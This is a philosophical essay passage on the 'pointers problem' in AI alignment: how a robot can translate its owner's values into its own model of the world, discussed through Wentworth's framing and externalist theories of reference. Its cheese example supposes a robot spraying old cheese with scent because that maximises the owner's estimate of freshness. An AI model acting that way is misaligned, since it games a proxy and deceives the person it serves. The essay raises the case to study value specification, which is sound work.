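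Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent who chooses actions by their expected value. If M is her picture of the world, X stands for the variables in it, and u says how much she values each way they could be, she chooses the action a that maximises

E_M[ u(X) | do(a) ].

She wants the world to be good, not just to look good to her, but she can only work with an estimate of u. Suppose she wants fresh cheese and judges freshness by smell. Her robot can replace some old cheese or spray it with a pleasant scent. She would be 90% sure that the replacement was fresh and 95% sure that the sprayed cheese was, so if the robot maximises her estimate, it will spray the cheese.

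The obvious remedy is for the robot to serve what she values instead of her estimate of it. But "gone off" is a variable in *her* picture, and the robot's picture may contain only moisture, acidity and counts of various bacteria. If Y stands for the robot's variables and M′ for its picture of the world, it needs a translation f that turns its variables into hers, so that it can maximise

E_M′[ u(f(Y)) | do(a) ].

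The pointers problem is to say which translation f between the robot's picture of the world and its owner's is the right one, if any is, and what would make it right. If the robot uses the owner's picture, it inherits her mistakes about what its actions will do. If it uses its own picture without a translation, her values aren't defined in that picture.

Her choices aren't enough to determine the translation. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour depends only on her estimates, and shows nothing about how she values things her choices can't affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet or influence. Some of her variables may not correspond to anything. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, no translation can be right. Variables such as trees are more promising. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the world, and examining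 one tells you something about the next, so a system with a very different picture of the world might still recognise the pattern.

### Would shared reference supply the translation?

Externalism seems to offer a way round the problem. Ann wanted water in 1750, and water is H₂O, although her picture of the world contained no molecules. If her goal was about H₂O all along, a modern robot could serve it using modern chemistry. The argument would run:

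1. What a person wants depends on what her words and concepts refer to, not on her theory of those things.
2. History and experts fix what they refer to.
3. A system that belongs to the same linguistic community can refer to the same things.
4. So the system can aim at what she wants without sharing her picture of the world.

The argument explains how someone can value the actual state of things even if she describes it badly. It is also a good reason for a robot to consult a botanist, and not just its owner, when the owner asks for a beech.

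However, on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, reference is easy because it doesn't require the ability to recognise the thing referred to. Luke can refer to Peano but couldn't pick him out of a group of mathematicians. Likewise, a robot might refer to cheese that has gone off without being able to tell which of its measurements to use to detect it. Even if externalism explains what the robot is referring to, the robot still has to find the right way to translate that into measurements.

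Premise 1 also fails for some desires. The astronaut who wanted to visit a star doesn't get what she wanted by reaching Venus, although "the Evening Star" refers to Venus. Historical chains can also lead to the wrong referent. Wheeler recalls Kripke's example of "Santa Claus", which originally named a saint but now refers to a fictional character. A child who wants Santa Claus to have a warm coat isn't concerned about the saint. And if Ostertag is right, history often leaves several candidates, as it does with H₂O and oxygen.

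Suppose the robot learns that its owner uses "gone off" both for cheese with bacteria that would make her ill and for cheese with a harmless mould that smells bad. She has never distinguished the two because the bacteria and the mould have always occurred together in her kitchen. She now buys a blue cheese that smells terrible but is perfectly safe. Her past use of the phrase doesn't determine whether the robot should throw the cheese away, and a microbiologist can tell her only what is in it. If she says that she minds getting ill but doesn't mind the smell, the robot can translate "gone off" as "would make her ill", but she may have just decided what the phrase means rather than reported what she already meant by it.
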